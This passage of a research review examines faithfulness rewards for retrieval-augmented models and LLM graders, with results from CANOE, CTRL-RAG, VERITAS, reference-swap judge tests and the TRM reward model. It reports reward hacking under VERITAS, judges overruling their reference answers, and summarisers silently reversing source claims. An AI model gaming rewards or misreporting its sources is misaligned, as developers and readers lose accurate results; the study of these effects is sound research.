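Dong and colleagues call this a "misleading override". One of the passages states that Sampras won Wimbledon every year from 1993 to 2000 except 1996, so the new answer contradicts the passage that seems to have prompted it. The model gave weight to the passage but misread it, and a strict faithfulness grader would have penalised the change.

Such cases are rare, according to Dong and colleagues. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, 87% of the changes turned a wrong answer into a right one. The exception was SciQ, a set of science exam questions, where good changes did not outnumber bad ones. Among the SciQ questions that the policy already had the knowledge to answer, the version built on Mistral got 83.7% right before the second model was used and 81.4% afterwards. The version built on Llama 3 improved from 80.3% to 80.6%. Dong and colleagues suspect that poor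 retrieval explains the Mistral result.

The second model had never received a reward for agreeing with documents. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned it on questions with known right answers, so any over-reliance on passages had another cause. Over-reliance in a policy therefore doesn't prove that a faithfulness reward caused it. To show that, researchers have to compare the same policy before and after training on such a reward.

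### Does the reward make a policy defer?

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, provide that comparison, although they wanted to increase deference rather than warn against it. Their method, CANOE, trains a policy on 10,000 short passages, each with a question. GPT-4o wrote the passages and questions from facts in Wikidata, an online database. For half of the items, they replaced the right answer with a similar but wrong one before GPT-4o wrote the passage, so the policy could not succeed by relying on its own knowledge.

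One of their sample questions asks for Super Mario's country of origin. Suppose the passage gives South Korea instead of Japan. The policy writes some reasoning, a long answer and a short answer, and can earn three points:

- One point if the short answer exactly matches the expected answer, here "South Korea".
- One point if the policy, given its own long answer in place of the passage, can work out "South Korea" from it.
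- One point for the right format.

A policy that always answers "Japan" gets one point out of three, and a policy that repeats the false passage gets all three, so GRPO makes the false answer more likely.

Si and colleagues also tested the policies trained with CANOE on false passages. They count the false answer as a success because they are measuring faithfulness, but the same numbers can also be used to measure how often a false passage misleads the policy. The table shows two of their tests that use the same 1,500 questions, one with false passages and one with true ones, and a third test with passages from ordinary retrieval. It also includes Context-DPO, an earlier method that trains on pairs of answers in which the better answer is the one that follows the passage.

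| Model | False passage: gives the false answer | True passage: gives the true answer | Retrieved passages: gives the known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 58.2% | 59.3% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3-8B with Context-DPO | 72.9% | 59.5% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3-8B with CANOE | 80.9% | 84.9% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.3% | 61.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B with CANOE | 87.4% | 88.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.7% | 79.6% | 57.8% |

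Qwen2.5-14B is the clearest case. Before training, it followed false passages 14 points less often than true ones, presumably because it sometimes detected that a passage was false. After training, the difference was about 1 point.

The Llama result is more ambiguous. The original model followed true and false passages about equally often, and neither very often, so it wasn't resisting falsehoods in particular. CANOE seems to have made it better at finding the answer in any passage. The model still gives more false answers when the passage is false, but part of the increase comes from better reading, not lost scepticism.

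CANOE training left the policies' factual knowledge intact. When Si and colleagues removed the passages from one of the tests and asked for the true answers, the trained policies did about as well as the untrained ones. With the passages present, the trained policies had followed them instead of that knowledge.

Half of CANOE's training passages are deliberately false, which is far from normal practice, so a fairer test of the argument would reward agreement with passages that are nearly all true. Si and colleagues came close to this in one experiment by replacing the false training passages with true ones. Llama-3-8B then averaged 67.8% over five short-answer tests, compared with 73.1% after full CANOE training and 51.9% before training.

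The paper doesn't break that average down, but we can estimate the part that comes from false passages. Three of the five tests use them, and the untrained model gave the false answer in 51.8% of those cases on average. If the trained policy scored as high on the other two tests as it did with full CANOE, its average on the false passages would be 67.5%. Even if it answered every question with a true passage correctly, that average would still be 62.4%. So training on true passages alone probably made the policy more likely to repeat false ones. This makes sense, because training only on reliable passages doesn't teach a policy when not to rely on them.

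### Rewarding what the document adds

CTRL-RAG, from the Chinese company Ant Group, rewards dependence on documents more directly. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, measure how much less likely an answer becomes when software removes the most important supporting document. For a question $q$, documents $D$ and an answer $y$ that is $T$ tokens long,

$$E(y) = \log P(y \mid q, D) - \min_{d}\, \log P(y \mid q, D \setminus \{d\}), \qquad R = \frac{E(y)}{\sqrt{T}},$$

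where $d$ runs over the supporting documents. If $E(y)$ is below a small positive threshold, the reward is zero. Dividing by the square root of the length limits the advantage of long answers.

Suppose the only supporting document for the question about the Dali's blackout is the early news story that blames a fire. The four-token answer "an engine-room fire" might have a probability of 0.4 with the story and 0.004 without it. The log probabilities differ by 4.6, so the reward is 2.3. The story makes "a loose wire" less likely, so $E(y)$ is negative for that answer and the reward is zero. GRPO then makes the false answer more likely and the true one less likely.

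Even when the document is right, a true answer can receive no reward. If the policy would give the loose wire as its answer with the same probability with or without the document, $E(y)$ is zero and so is the reward.

Tan and colleagues recognise that their reward can produce what they call "faithfully wrong" answers. To address this, they rescale the reward to between 0 and 1 within each group and multiply it by a correctness score, which is 1 if the response contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A false answer then receives no reward, but neither does a true answer that comes from the policy's own knowledge, as before. The method also requires a reference answer.

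After fine-tuning, a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering averaged 81.6% on seven benchmarks. Further training with the correctness score alone raised this to 83.6%, with the document reward alone to 83.8%, and with the product of the two to 85.0%. The document reward doesn't check whether an answer is true, yet it did as well as the correctness score, presumably because the documents for these questions usually contain the right answer. None of the seven benchmarks measures whether the policy still gives the true answer when the documents are false. Tan and colleagues list as a limitation that their reward may penalise the right answer when the documents are wrong and the policy's memory is right.

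Tan and colleagues' training records offer some indirect evidence of deference. As training went on, the policy's answers became steadily less likely without the key document, which they interpret as a move away from the policy's own knowledge. But the reward favors almost exactly this drop in likelihood, and a policy can increase the drop by citing documents more. Tokens such as document numbers received high scores, and a policy would be unlikely to write "document 2" if document 2 weren't there. Accuracy without any documents stayed about the same throughout training.

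### What deference costs

Suppose the retrieved documents are right on 90 of 100 questions. From memory, the policy would answer 60 of those 90 correctly, and 6 of the other 10. A policy that always follows the documents scores 90. One that ignores them scores 66. One that uses memory only when the documents are wrong scores 96, with 90 correct answers from the documents and 6 from memory.

Deference therefore costs 6 points compared with perfect judgement and gains 24 compared with ignoring the documents. Most policies fall somewhere in between, and for them the comparison depends on the questions where only one of the two is right. There are 30 questions on which only the documents are right and 6 on which only the policy is. If the policy insists on its own answer for a share $b$ of the 30 and a share $a$ of the 6, its score is

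$$90 - 30b + 6a.$$

This exceeds 90 only if $a$ is more than five times $b$. A policy that stands by its own answer on half of the 6 and a fifth of the 30 scores 87, so it would score higher if it never stood by its own answer. If it wrongly stands by its own answer on only a twentieth of the 30, it scores 91.5.

The balance changes as the documents get worse. The next table assumes that the policy's own knowledge is still right on two-thirds of the questions where the documents are right and on 60% of the others. The last column shows how many times more likely the policy must be to reject a wrong document than a right one to do better than always deferring to the documents. This ratio covers only questions where either the documents or the policy's own knowledge is right, but not both.

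| Documents right | Always follow | Own knowledge | Perfect choice | Times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 66.0 | 96.0 | 5.0 |
| 80 | 80 | 65.3 | 92.0 | 2.2 |
| 70 | 70 | 64.7 | 88.0 | 1.3 |
| 64.3 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 85.7 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 0.6 |

If $x$ is the share of questions on which the documents are right, a policy scores $x$ by always following them and $0.6 + x/15$ by answering from its own knowledge. The two scores are equal at $x = 9/14$, or about 64%. Below that, the policy would do better to ignore the documents. Well above it, always following them is hard to beat without good judgement about which documents to doubt, an ability some researchers call situated faithfulness.

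The example may overstate how often the policy's memory is right when the documents are wrong. Language models learn from much the same web that search engines index, so a misconception that is common in search results is probably in the model's weights too. If the policy were right on only 1 of the 10 questions where the documents are wrong, perfect judgement would score 91, just one point more than always deferring to the documents.

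CANOE's results give a rough estimate of when the training improves accuracy overall. With true passages, it raised Llama-3-8B's share of true answers by 25.6 points. With false passages, it could have lowered that share by at most 41.8 points, because the original model gave the false answer 58.2% of the time and so was right at most 41.8% of the time. Even in that worst case, the training improves overall accuracy if more than 62% of passages are true. In the test with retrieved passages, which are often noisy and sometimes lack the answer, accuracy rose by 6.9 points.

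Context-DPO had a worse tradeoff. It raised Llama-3-8B's rate of false answers on false passages by almost 15 points, with no real gain on true passages and a one-point loss on retrieved ones. Training can therefore make a policy defer more to documents without making it better at using good ones.

### Faithfulness rewards that raise accuracy

Rewarding faithfulness sometimes improves accuracy, whereas accuracy should suffer if the main effect were deference to documents. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studies Search-R1, a policy that can search several times before it answers. Its training rewarded only final answers that exactly matched the known answer, and its reasoning often ignored or misused the search results. The paper's method, VERITAS, adds a reward when the reasoning after each search properly uses the results.

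This reward comes from a 14-billion-parameter grader trained on about 24,000 verdicts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The grader agreed with a human annotator on 91 of 100 test cases. With the added reward, average accuracy on seven question sets rose from 43.1% to 44.7%, and the share of faithful reasoning rose from 60.8% to 69.7%. Three repeat runs gave accuracies between 44.2% and 44.6%, so the accuracy gain looks real but small.

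A right answer earned 1 point and faithful reasoning only 0.05, so the policy could never increase its reward by giving up a right answer to agree with a document. Accuracy fell when Zhou and colleagues raised the faithfulness weight above 0.05. The successful run also introduced the faithfulness reward only after the first pass through the training data. When the reward was present from the start, reasoning became even more faithful, at 76.6%, but accuracy was only 43.3%, about the same as without the reward. Zhou and colleagues describe this as reward hacking.

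A small reward for faithfulness can help when a stronger reward for correctness counterbalances it. All of the searches in VERITAS ran on Wikipedia, where most documents were probably reliable. VERITAS also relied mainly on its correctness reward, which isn't available for open questions without known answers.

### When agreement with the source is the goal

For some tasks, the user wants the model to defer to the document. A summary of a contract should report its terms even if one of them is unenforceable, and Si and colleagues give legal summaries as a reason to train for faithfulness. Notes from a medical appointment should record the symptoms the patient described, even if they don't fit the diagnosis. A grader would be wrong to mark "The patient reports no chest pain" as false on medical grounds, because the sentence is only about what the patient said.

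Current models often rely too little on the documents they are given. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that are identical except for their central claim. One version makes a claim that models tend to accept, and the other makes a conflicting claim. Both present the claim as the conclusion of a large study. The researchers asked 22 versions of language models to summarise each document. They counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer.

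Every model was less faithful to documents it disagreed with, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, faithfully summarising 66.7% of the documents it disagreed with. Larger models usually had larger gaps. The gap was 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 26.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. Asking the 70-billion-parameter version to reason in writing first increased its gap to 40.7 points.

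Much of the effect appeared during preference training with DPO. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, the gap grew from 4.2 points before that stage to 31.2 after it. On documents about safety or social bias, the share of summaries that reported the opposite of the source without telling the reader also rose, from 6.2% to 46.9%. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference data had marked faithful summaries of objectionable claims as the worse answers.

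This limits the over-reliance argument but doesn't refute it. The same model can rely on a passage too much for a trivia question, where its own prior is weak, and too little for a claim about vaccines. On subjective topics, where the models presumably had no strong prior, they summarised nearly everything faithfully. A reward based only on correctness could also favour a policy that silently corrects its source, even though the corrected claim misreports the document. Saying openly that the source is wrong would serve the reader better.

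### Which premises have been measured

The best-measured premise is that a grader that checks whether answers agree with documents rewards errors the documents support and penalises truths they don't support. GopherCite's raters and the RAGferee models both did this, though on questions or documents chosen to be difficult. Documents are certainly sometimes wrong or irrelevant, but none of these experiments measures how often this happens in ordinary searches, and the harm from deferring to documents depends on that number more than on any other.

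CANOE shows that a reward for agreement can make a policy repeat false passages more often. An ordinary faithfulness reward, based on mostly true documents, could plausibly have the same effect. This would fit CANOE's averages, but it still needs a direct test. Ma and colleagues' experiments with TRM don't test it, because they include no policy trained on faithfulness alone.

The claim that deference reduces accuracy is the weakest of the four. It is true by definition on any question where the document is wrong and the policy would otherwise have been right. Over a whole set of questions, though, CANOE's policies gained accuracy with retrieved passages, and Context-DPO's lost only about a point. A net loss is plausible where sources are poor or where the policy is good at spotting bad ones, but these experiments don't show one.

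## Weighing documents against the grader's own knowledge

A model or grader that may overrule its documents can do better than one that always defers to them only if it can tell which documents to doubt. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call this situated faithfulness. A model has it if it answers correctly whether or not the context (the text supplied with the question) is right.

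They ask every question twice, once with a true context and once with a false one, and average the two accuracies:

$$SF = \frac{\text{Acc}_t + \text{Acc}_f}{2}.$$

A model could get everything right with true contexts, so $\text{Acc}_t$ can reach 1. A false context shouldn't help, so $\text{Acc}_f$ can at best equal $k$, the model's accuracy with no context. The highest possible average of the two is therefore $(1+k)/2$. For example, a model with an accuracy of 0.66 with no context can score at most 0.83.

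A model that always follows the context scores 0.5, while one that ignores it scores 0.66. Always following the documents worked much better in the earlier example because most of them were right, but this score weights true and false contexts equally. If 90% of documents are right, gaining ten points of accuracy on false contexts raises overall accuracy by only one point, while losing ten on true contexts lowers it by nine. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model suits a search engine with mostly good results.

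### Choosing between two answers

RedditQA, one of six question sets that Huang and colleagues used, takes its false contexts from real mistakes in Reddit posts. GPT-4o answered 84.1% of the RedditQA questions correctly from memory, but only 12.5% when the prompt included the mistaken post. Part of that drop occurred because the model followed the prompt's instruction to use the context.

They then tried several ways of choosing between the model's own answer and the context's. These are the scores averaged over all six sets:

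| Method | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge, no context | 59.0 | 47.4 |
| Context, with an instruction to use it | 51.7 | 51.0 |
| Own answer if the model is confident in it, otherwise the context's | 66.9 | 58.7 |
| Warning that the context may be wrong | 68.9 | 55.7 |
| Written comparison of the two answers | 69.5 | 53.5 |
| Written comparison after training | – | 62.4 |
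| Ceiling | 79.5 | 73.7 |

For GPT-4o mini, nearly all the gain came from a warning in the prompt, which also put the context after the question. The written comparison added less than a point. GPT-4o's score rose by up to 24.2 points from 53.9.

Llama-3-8B did worse when it had to reason about the conflict between a document and its own knowledge. When asked which city Richard Daley governed as mayor for 21 years, it correctly listed his years in Chicago, then chose Philadelphia because a false document described his time there in detail. A fixed rule based on the model's confidence in its own answer worked better. A similar rule based on its confidence in the document's answer scored only 50.0, so the model's confidence was a more reliable guide to whether its own answer was correct than to whether the document's was.

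The training in the last row of methods uses DPO on pairs of arguments the model wrote itself. In each pair, the preferred argument defends whichever is correct, the context or the model's own answer, and the rejected argument defends the other. In a smaller experiment, arguments written by GPT-4o worked slightly less well than the model's own (an average of 55.3 against 57.0). Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's arguments rest on facts the smaller model doesn't know, so training on them teaches it to make things up.

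A model's accuracy from memory isn't an absolute ceiling on its accuracy with false contexts. On one set of questions, GPT-4o mini got 25.3% right with false contexts and only 20.0% from memory, perhaps because even a false passage can help it recall the right answer.

### Training a policy to ignore a bad document

Later work used reinforcement learning. Ordinary GRPO fails when a false document misleads the policy every time, because all of the policy's answers score 0 and it learns nothing. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces Knowledgeable-R1, which also samples answers that the policy writes without the document and compares both kinds of answer in one pool.

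Suppose the four answers written with the document all score 0, and two of the four written from memory score 1. The mean of all eight scores is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.75 before any division by the standard deviation. Training then makes the policy more likely to write those answers even with the document in its input. Wrong answers from memory get a reduced penalty, which keeps memory available as a fallback even when most training documents are good.

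On a test with deliberately false documents, Knowledgeable-R1 got 37.3% right, compared with 19.7% for ordinary GRPO. The untrained model got 8.1% with the documents and 25.8% without them. But Knowledgeable-R1's reward requires an exact match with a known answer, so the method can't by itself train a policy on open questions.

Work from 2026 addresses both too much and too little reliance on documents. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) fine-tunes models to fall back on their own knowledge when the retrieved evidence is unreliable. Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, address the opposite fault, in which a network's deeper layers overwrite information from the context with memorised knowledge. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) concludes that existing methods still tend to favour either the documents or the model's own knowledge.

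### Judges that reject the answer key

When a language model grades answers against a reference answer, its own knowledge can interfere. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this on thirteen models in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) by replacing reference answers with wrong ones.

In a random swap, the new reference is an answer of the same type from another question. For example, the number of University of California campuses becomes 126 instead of 10. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplies a believable wrong answer, for example that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. GPT-4o then writes one sentence giving the original answer and one giving the swapped answer. The judge should accept whichever sentence matches the reference it is given.

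On SciQ, the set of science exam questions, random swaps cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

GPT-4o's 49.8% looks like coin-flipping, but it isn't. The published breakdown shows how often each judge accepted the two sentences when the reference was false:

| Judge | Random swap: accepts the false answer | Random swap: accepts the true answer | Plausible swap: accepts the false answer | Plausible swap: accepts the true answer |
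|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% | 60.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 57.9% | 94.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% | 99.8% | 3.6% |

After a random swap, GPT-4o rejected almost everything. It seems to have rejected the false answer for being false and the true one for not matching the reference. Over-reliance on the judge's own knowledge, which Lee and colleagues blame, explains only the first of these rejections, because a judge that relied on its knowledge alone would have accepted the true answer. Qwen-2.5-72B behaved more like such a judge.

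These differences would strongly affect training. If GPT-4o supplied the rewards, most answers to a question with an absurd reference would score 0, and under GRPO the policy would learn little from that question. Rewards from Qwen-2.5-72B would on balance favor the true answer, while those from GPT-5, the most accurate judge by the study's measure, would train the policy to give the false one.

With plausible swaps, all four judges favoured the false answer, even though Lee and colleagues kept only the plausible errors that every judge had recognised as wrong when asked directly. This suggests that a judge's knowledge won't reliably protect training from a faulty answer key, because real answer keys are much more likely to contain plausible errors than absurd ones.

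Two further tests support the idea that judges lose accuracy because the reference conflicts with their beliefs. When the new reference was the judge's own wrong answer, accuracy hardly changed, so the judges could follow the instructions. When the reference was a person, swapping in a famous name lowered accuracy more than swapping in an obscure one. For the question of who played the Elephant Man, "Dwayne Johnson" is easy to recognise as wrong, while a name the judge has barely seen is harder to rule out.

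Prompting didn't fix the problem. The table gives the number of points that GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell after each kind of swap:

| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Go only by the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples of swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reason in writing first | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Reason several times and take a vote | 65.4 | 11.8 |

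Having the judge write out its reasoning helped when the error in the reference was plausible but lowered accuracy when it was absurd. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one, and in every case the judge had openly overruled the reference. For instance, when the reference named "Bing Russell" as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the judge wrote that the answer should be Shere Khan.

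### Is the judge failing or thinking?

Whether a judge should rely on the reference or its own knowledge depends on what it was asked to do. The prompt asked whether an answer agreed with the reference, so a judge that rejects "Bing Russell" has got the task wrong. Following the reference is useful because the reference may be newer than the judge's training data, or the question may be about a fictional world. A judge that applies its own standard without saying so also makes scores hard to interpret, because readers can't tell which standard produced them.

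But someone training a policy usually wants true answers, and the reference answer is only a means to that end. When a reference answer in NaturalReasoning gives a wrong derivative, a judge that doesn't reward that derivative is doing what the developer would want, regardless of the prompt's instructions.

A judge that can only answer "correct" or "incorrect" has to choose between checking whether the answer matches the reference and checking whether it is true. A better design would ask for the two judgments separately, then send cases where they disagree to a person or leave them out of training. TRM similarly separates the two judgments for each sentence, but uses documents instead of a reference answer.

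### Do stronger judges drift more?

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) also found in *Task Matters* that judges tended to rely on their own knowledge. They compared GPT-4o's verdicts on 50 answers with those of two human annotators. The annotators agreed with each other at 0.90, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.79.

One of the disputed answers came from a passage with absurd advice on toothache. The question was whether toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The model's answer agreed, but recommended sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. That verdict is wrong as a check against the reference, but it is a much better reward than marking the answer correct.

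Sun and colleagues warn that stronger models may make judge bias worse, but the GPT-5.2 results they cite come from answering questions, not judging. Those results therefore don't necessarily conflict with GPT-5's near-perfect use of swapped references. Their main evidence also shows an error in the opposite direction, with GPT-5.2 relying too much on the document. When told to ignore a passage and answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge to 33.7% with a plausible one that contradicted it.

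Another of their results supports the warning better. When GPT-5.2 had to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one it agreed with. But answering a question from an implausible passage is harder than checking whether two short answers match. The test of GPT-5 as a judge is more direct evidence, though GPT-5.2 could behave differently.

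Larger judges don't always follow the material they are given more closely. On questions people had typed into Google, random swaps lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score by 23.7 points and the 32-billion-parameter version's by 30.4. Training a model to reason before it answers may matter more. On SciQ, random swaps reduced the ordinary Qwen-3-30B's score to 49.3%, but its reasoning version's only to 85.2%. Reasoning isn't enough by itself, however, since the reasoning version of the much smaller Qwen-3-4B scored only 58.3%.

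### Rewards from the model's own knowledge

A model that knows enough to catch some false references might also be able to supply a reward without any search during training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a reward at Baidu in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, KLCF, aims to make a policy say more of what it already knows and less of what it doesn't.

The preparation does use retrieval. The base model (the model before this training) answers each question eight times. Software splits the answers into claims and checks them against a copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims, without duplicates and trivia, become a checklist of about 11 facts per question. The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a truthfulness reward model to score a claim from 0 to 1 without seeing any documents.

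During reinforcement learning, a grader marks each checklist fact as consistent with the policy's answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. With $C$, $X$ and $M$ for the three counts and $\bar s$ for the average truthfulness score of the answer's claims, the factual part of the reward is

$$R = \frac14\cdot\frac{C}{C+X+M} + \frac14\cdot\frac{C}{C+X} + \frac12\,\bar s.$$

Smaller terms cover length, format and general quality.

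Suppose the checklist for the Baltimore bridge has four facts: the date, the pier, the loss of power and the loose wire. An answer gets the first three right but blames an engine-room fire instead of the wire, so $C=3$, $X=1$ and $M=0$. If its claims average 0.8 for truthfulness, the reward is 0.19 + 0.19 + 0.40, or about 0.78. If the answer blamed the wire and its average rose to 0.9, the reward would be 0.95.

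Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with different parts of the reward. FActScore gives the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, coverage compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32, and GPT-4.1 judged which answers were better:

| Reward | FActScore | Coverage on LongWiki | Preferred to the base model's answers on Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8% | 66.1% | – |
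| FActScore, with retrieval | 54.8% | 53.2% | 35.9% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 67.8% | 81.5% |
| Truthfulness model only | 69.6% | 36.9% | 15.3% |
| Checklist and truthfulness model | 61.2% | 68.1% | 65.5% |

With the truthfulness model alone, the policy gave accurate answers with too little information. The checklist alone improved coverage but hardly affected accuracy. Combining the two beat the retrieval-based reward on all three measures. After about 20 hours of preparation, each training step took 212 seconds, compared with 1,141 for the retrieval-based reward.

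The truthfulness model is right about 83% of the time on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims. In practice it could still flag more true claims than false ones, because Wikipedia supported about 21 of the base model's claims for every one it refuted. At that ratio, 1,000 claims would include about 954 true ones and 46 false ones. If the model is equally accurate on both, it would flag about 157 of the true claims and 38 of the false ones. Averaging its scores and using them alongside a checklist reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

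The policy also can't learn anything new from KLCF. If none of the base model's eight answers mentioned the loose wire, the checklist won't either, and only the truthfulness model could penalise the claim about the fire. That model began as a copy of the same base model, so it may well make the same mistake. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce the base model's errors, and count on the Wikipedia labels to correct some of them. The labels can't help when Wikipedia doesn't address a claim, as was the case for about 17% of them, or when a claim concerns events after July 2025, when the copy of Wikipedia was made.

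### When own knowledge should win

Suppose a document and a grader's memory give different answers, so that at most one of them is right. Let $d$ be the chance that this kind of document is right, and $k$ the chance that the grader's memory is right on this kind of question. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of memory are

$$\frac{k\,(1-d)}{d\,(1-k)},$$

which is above 1 exactly when $k$ is greater than $d$. With a forum post that is right half the time and a memory that is right 95% of the time, the odds are 19 to 1 for memory. With an official report that is right 98% of the time and a memory that is right 80% of the time, they are about 12 to 1 for the report.

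A grader should therefore rely on its own knowledge over a poor source when the facts are stable and widely known. For example, it should reject the claim that Red Bull gives people wings, however many pages quote the slogan. Common misconceptions are an exception because the grader's errors tend to match the document's, so its confidence is weaker evidence that it is right.

For recent events and obscure facts, a grader should usually follow the document over its own knowledge. If its training data end before the NTSB published its findings on the Dali, they can't include the loose wire, but they may well include early speculation about other causes. For obscure facts, even a mediocre page may be more reliable than the grader's recall. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o's own accuracy ranged from 90.7% on trivia questions to 39.0% on ClashEval, a set covering several specialised domains.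 If the documents are right 80% of the time, GPT-4o should use its own answers for trivia and the documents for ClashEval.

The judges that Lee and colleagues tested already behave a little like this. Swapped references did more damage on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, which suggests that the judges deferred more to the reference where their own knowledge was likely to be out of date. But the plausible swaps show that a judge can easily accept an error it would recognise if asked directly. It may therefore help to have a grader answer the question from memory and record its confidence before it compares an answer with a document.

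## Judging each sentence by faithfulness, then reasons, then correctness

The Thinking-supervised Reward Model (TRM) works in the opposite order, comparing each sentence of an answer with the documents before using its own knowledge to decide whether the sentence is true. Ma and colleagues, from the Chinese company Tencent and two universities, modelled this on how people check first whether an answer matches its source, then whether the source is believable.

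The Thinking Reward Model in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) is a different grader with the same initials. It scores the quality of a model's written reasoning. Its training data contain only reasoning that reached the right final answer, so it doesn't learn to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Two annotators for each sentence

Ma and colleagues collected 2,133 questions on everyday topics that people had typed in Chinese into Tencent's search engine. Each question had about four answers, for a total of 8,648. A script split the answers into 93,322 sentences, about eleven per answer.

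One annotator marked whether each sentence was faithful to the documents. A second annotator, given the question, documents, answer and faithfulness label, then decided whether each sentence was correct. This annotator could also search the web, and wrote a short reason that started from the faithfulness label. In total, 13.14% of the sentences were labeled incorrect.

For testing, Ma and colleagues set aside 214 questions with 864 answers and 9,254 sentences. About 1,120 of those sentences (12.14%) were incorrect.

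### What the grader writes

TRM began as an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, one of the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. It takes a question, the documents and an answer with numbered sentences. For each sentence, it writes a faithfulness label (1 or 0), a reason, and a correctness label (1 or 0).

One sentence about the E-Commerce Law repeats a false claim from the documents that sellers owe three to ten times the price. TRM gave it a 1 for faithfulness. It then wrote that the law doesn't set a specific ratio, so the sentence contains a factual error, and gave it a 0 for correctness. The documents do state a ratio, so the objection probably came from the model's own knowledge.

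The order matters because a language model generates text from left to right, so the reason can depend on the faithfulness label, and the correctness label can depend on both.

In the supervised stage, the model learns to reproduce the annotators' labels and reasons. For an input $x$ and a target text with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

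averaged over the examples. Every token has the same weight in this sum. If a reason is 30 tokens long, the correctness label has a thirtieth of the reason's weight, so this stage mostly teaches the model to write reasons like an annotator's.

### Rewarding the two labels

The reinforcement stage rewards the labels directly. The reward for a sentence is

$$r = c + 0.5\,f,$$

where $c$ is presumably 1 if the grader's correctness label matches the annotator's and 0 if it doesn't, and $f$ is the same for faithfulness. Ma and colleagues only call them "scores", but rewarding the grader for writing 1 regardless of the truth would make no sense.

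They add a bonus for marking an incorrect sentence as incorrect and a penalty for missing one. They don't give the size of either, so the last column here assumes 1 for both. The sentence is the one about the E-Commerce Law, which the annotators labelled faithful but incorrect:

| Grader's labels | $c$ | $f$ | Reward without the bonus | Reward with the bonus or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, incorrect | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
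| Unfaithful, incorrect | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Faithful, correct | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A grader that treated its documents as correct would give the labels in the last row. Without the penalty, it would still get a third of the full reward.

This stage uses the GRPO training algorithm and gives no reward for the written reason. It took about 24 hours on 128 graphics processors, compared with about four hours for the supervised stage, and its initial learning rate was 60 times lower.

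### How many errors it finds

A grader that called every test sentence correct would be right 88% of the time but would find no errors. Ma and colleagues therefore report two other measures. The first is the F1 score on incorrect sentences, which combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that are incorrect) with recall (the share of incorrect sentences that the grader flags), using the same formula as VeriScore's combined score. The second is the detection rate, which is how often the grader picks out the worst answer to a question, meaning the one with the largest share of incorrect sentences.

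They compare TRM with an outcome-supervised model and with a process-supervised model trained on the correctness labels alone. All the graders started from the same 32-billion-parameter model. The first row of the table shows the scores a grader could get without any skill. Flagging every sentence gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.121, and guessing among four answers finds the worst about a quarter of the time.

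| Grader | F1 on incorrect sentences | Finds the worst answer |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 0.217 | about 0.25 |
| Outcome-supervised | 0.256 | 0.322 |
| Process-supervised | 0.319 | 0.348 |
| TRM without reasons | 0.324 | 0.348 |
| TRM | 0.338 | 0.364 |
| TRM with reinforcement learning | 0.345 | 0.369 |

Every grader does better than guessing, but even the best one fails to identify the worst answer for most questions. The outcome-supervised model's F1 is low partly because it gives each answer only one score, which the test copies to every sentence.

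Ma and colleagues report gains of 6.5% in F1 and 5.9% in detection over the best grader that isn't a version of TRM, but those numbers match a comparison between the final model and TRM without reasons. The gains over the process-supervised model are 7.9% and 6.1%, so they slightly understate their result.

These gains are relative, though. The absolute gain in detection is 2.1 points, or four or five more questions out of 214. Reinforcement learning accounts for one of those questions. Adding the faithfulness label without the reasons accounts for none of them and raises F1 by less than half a point.

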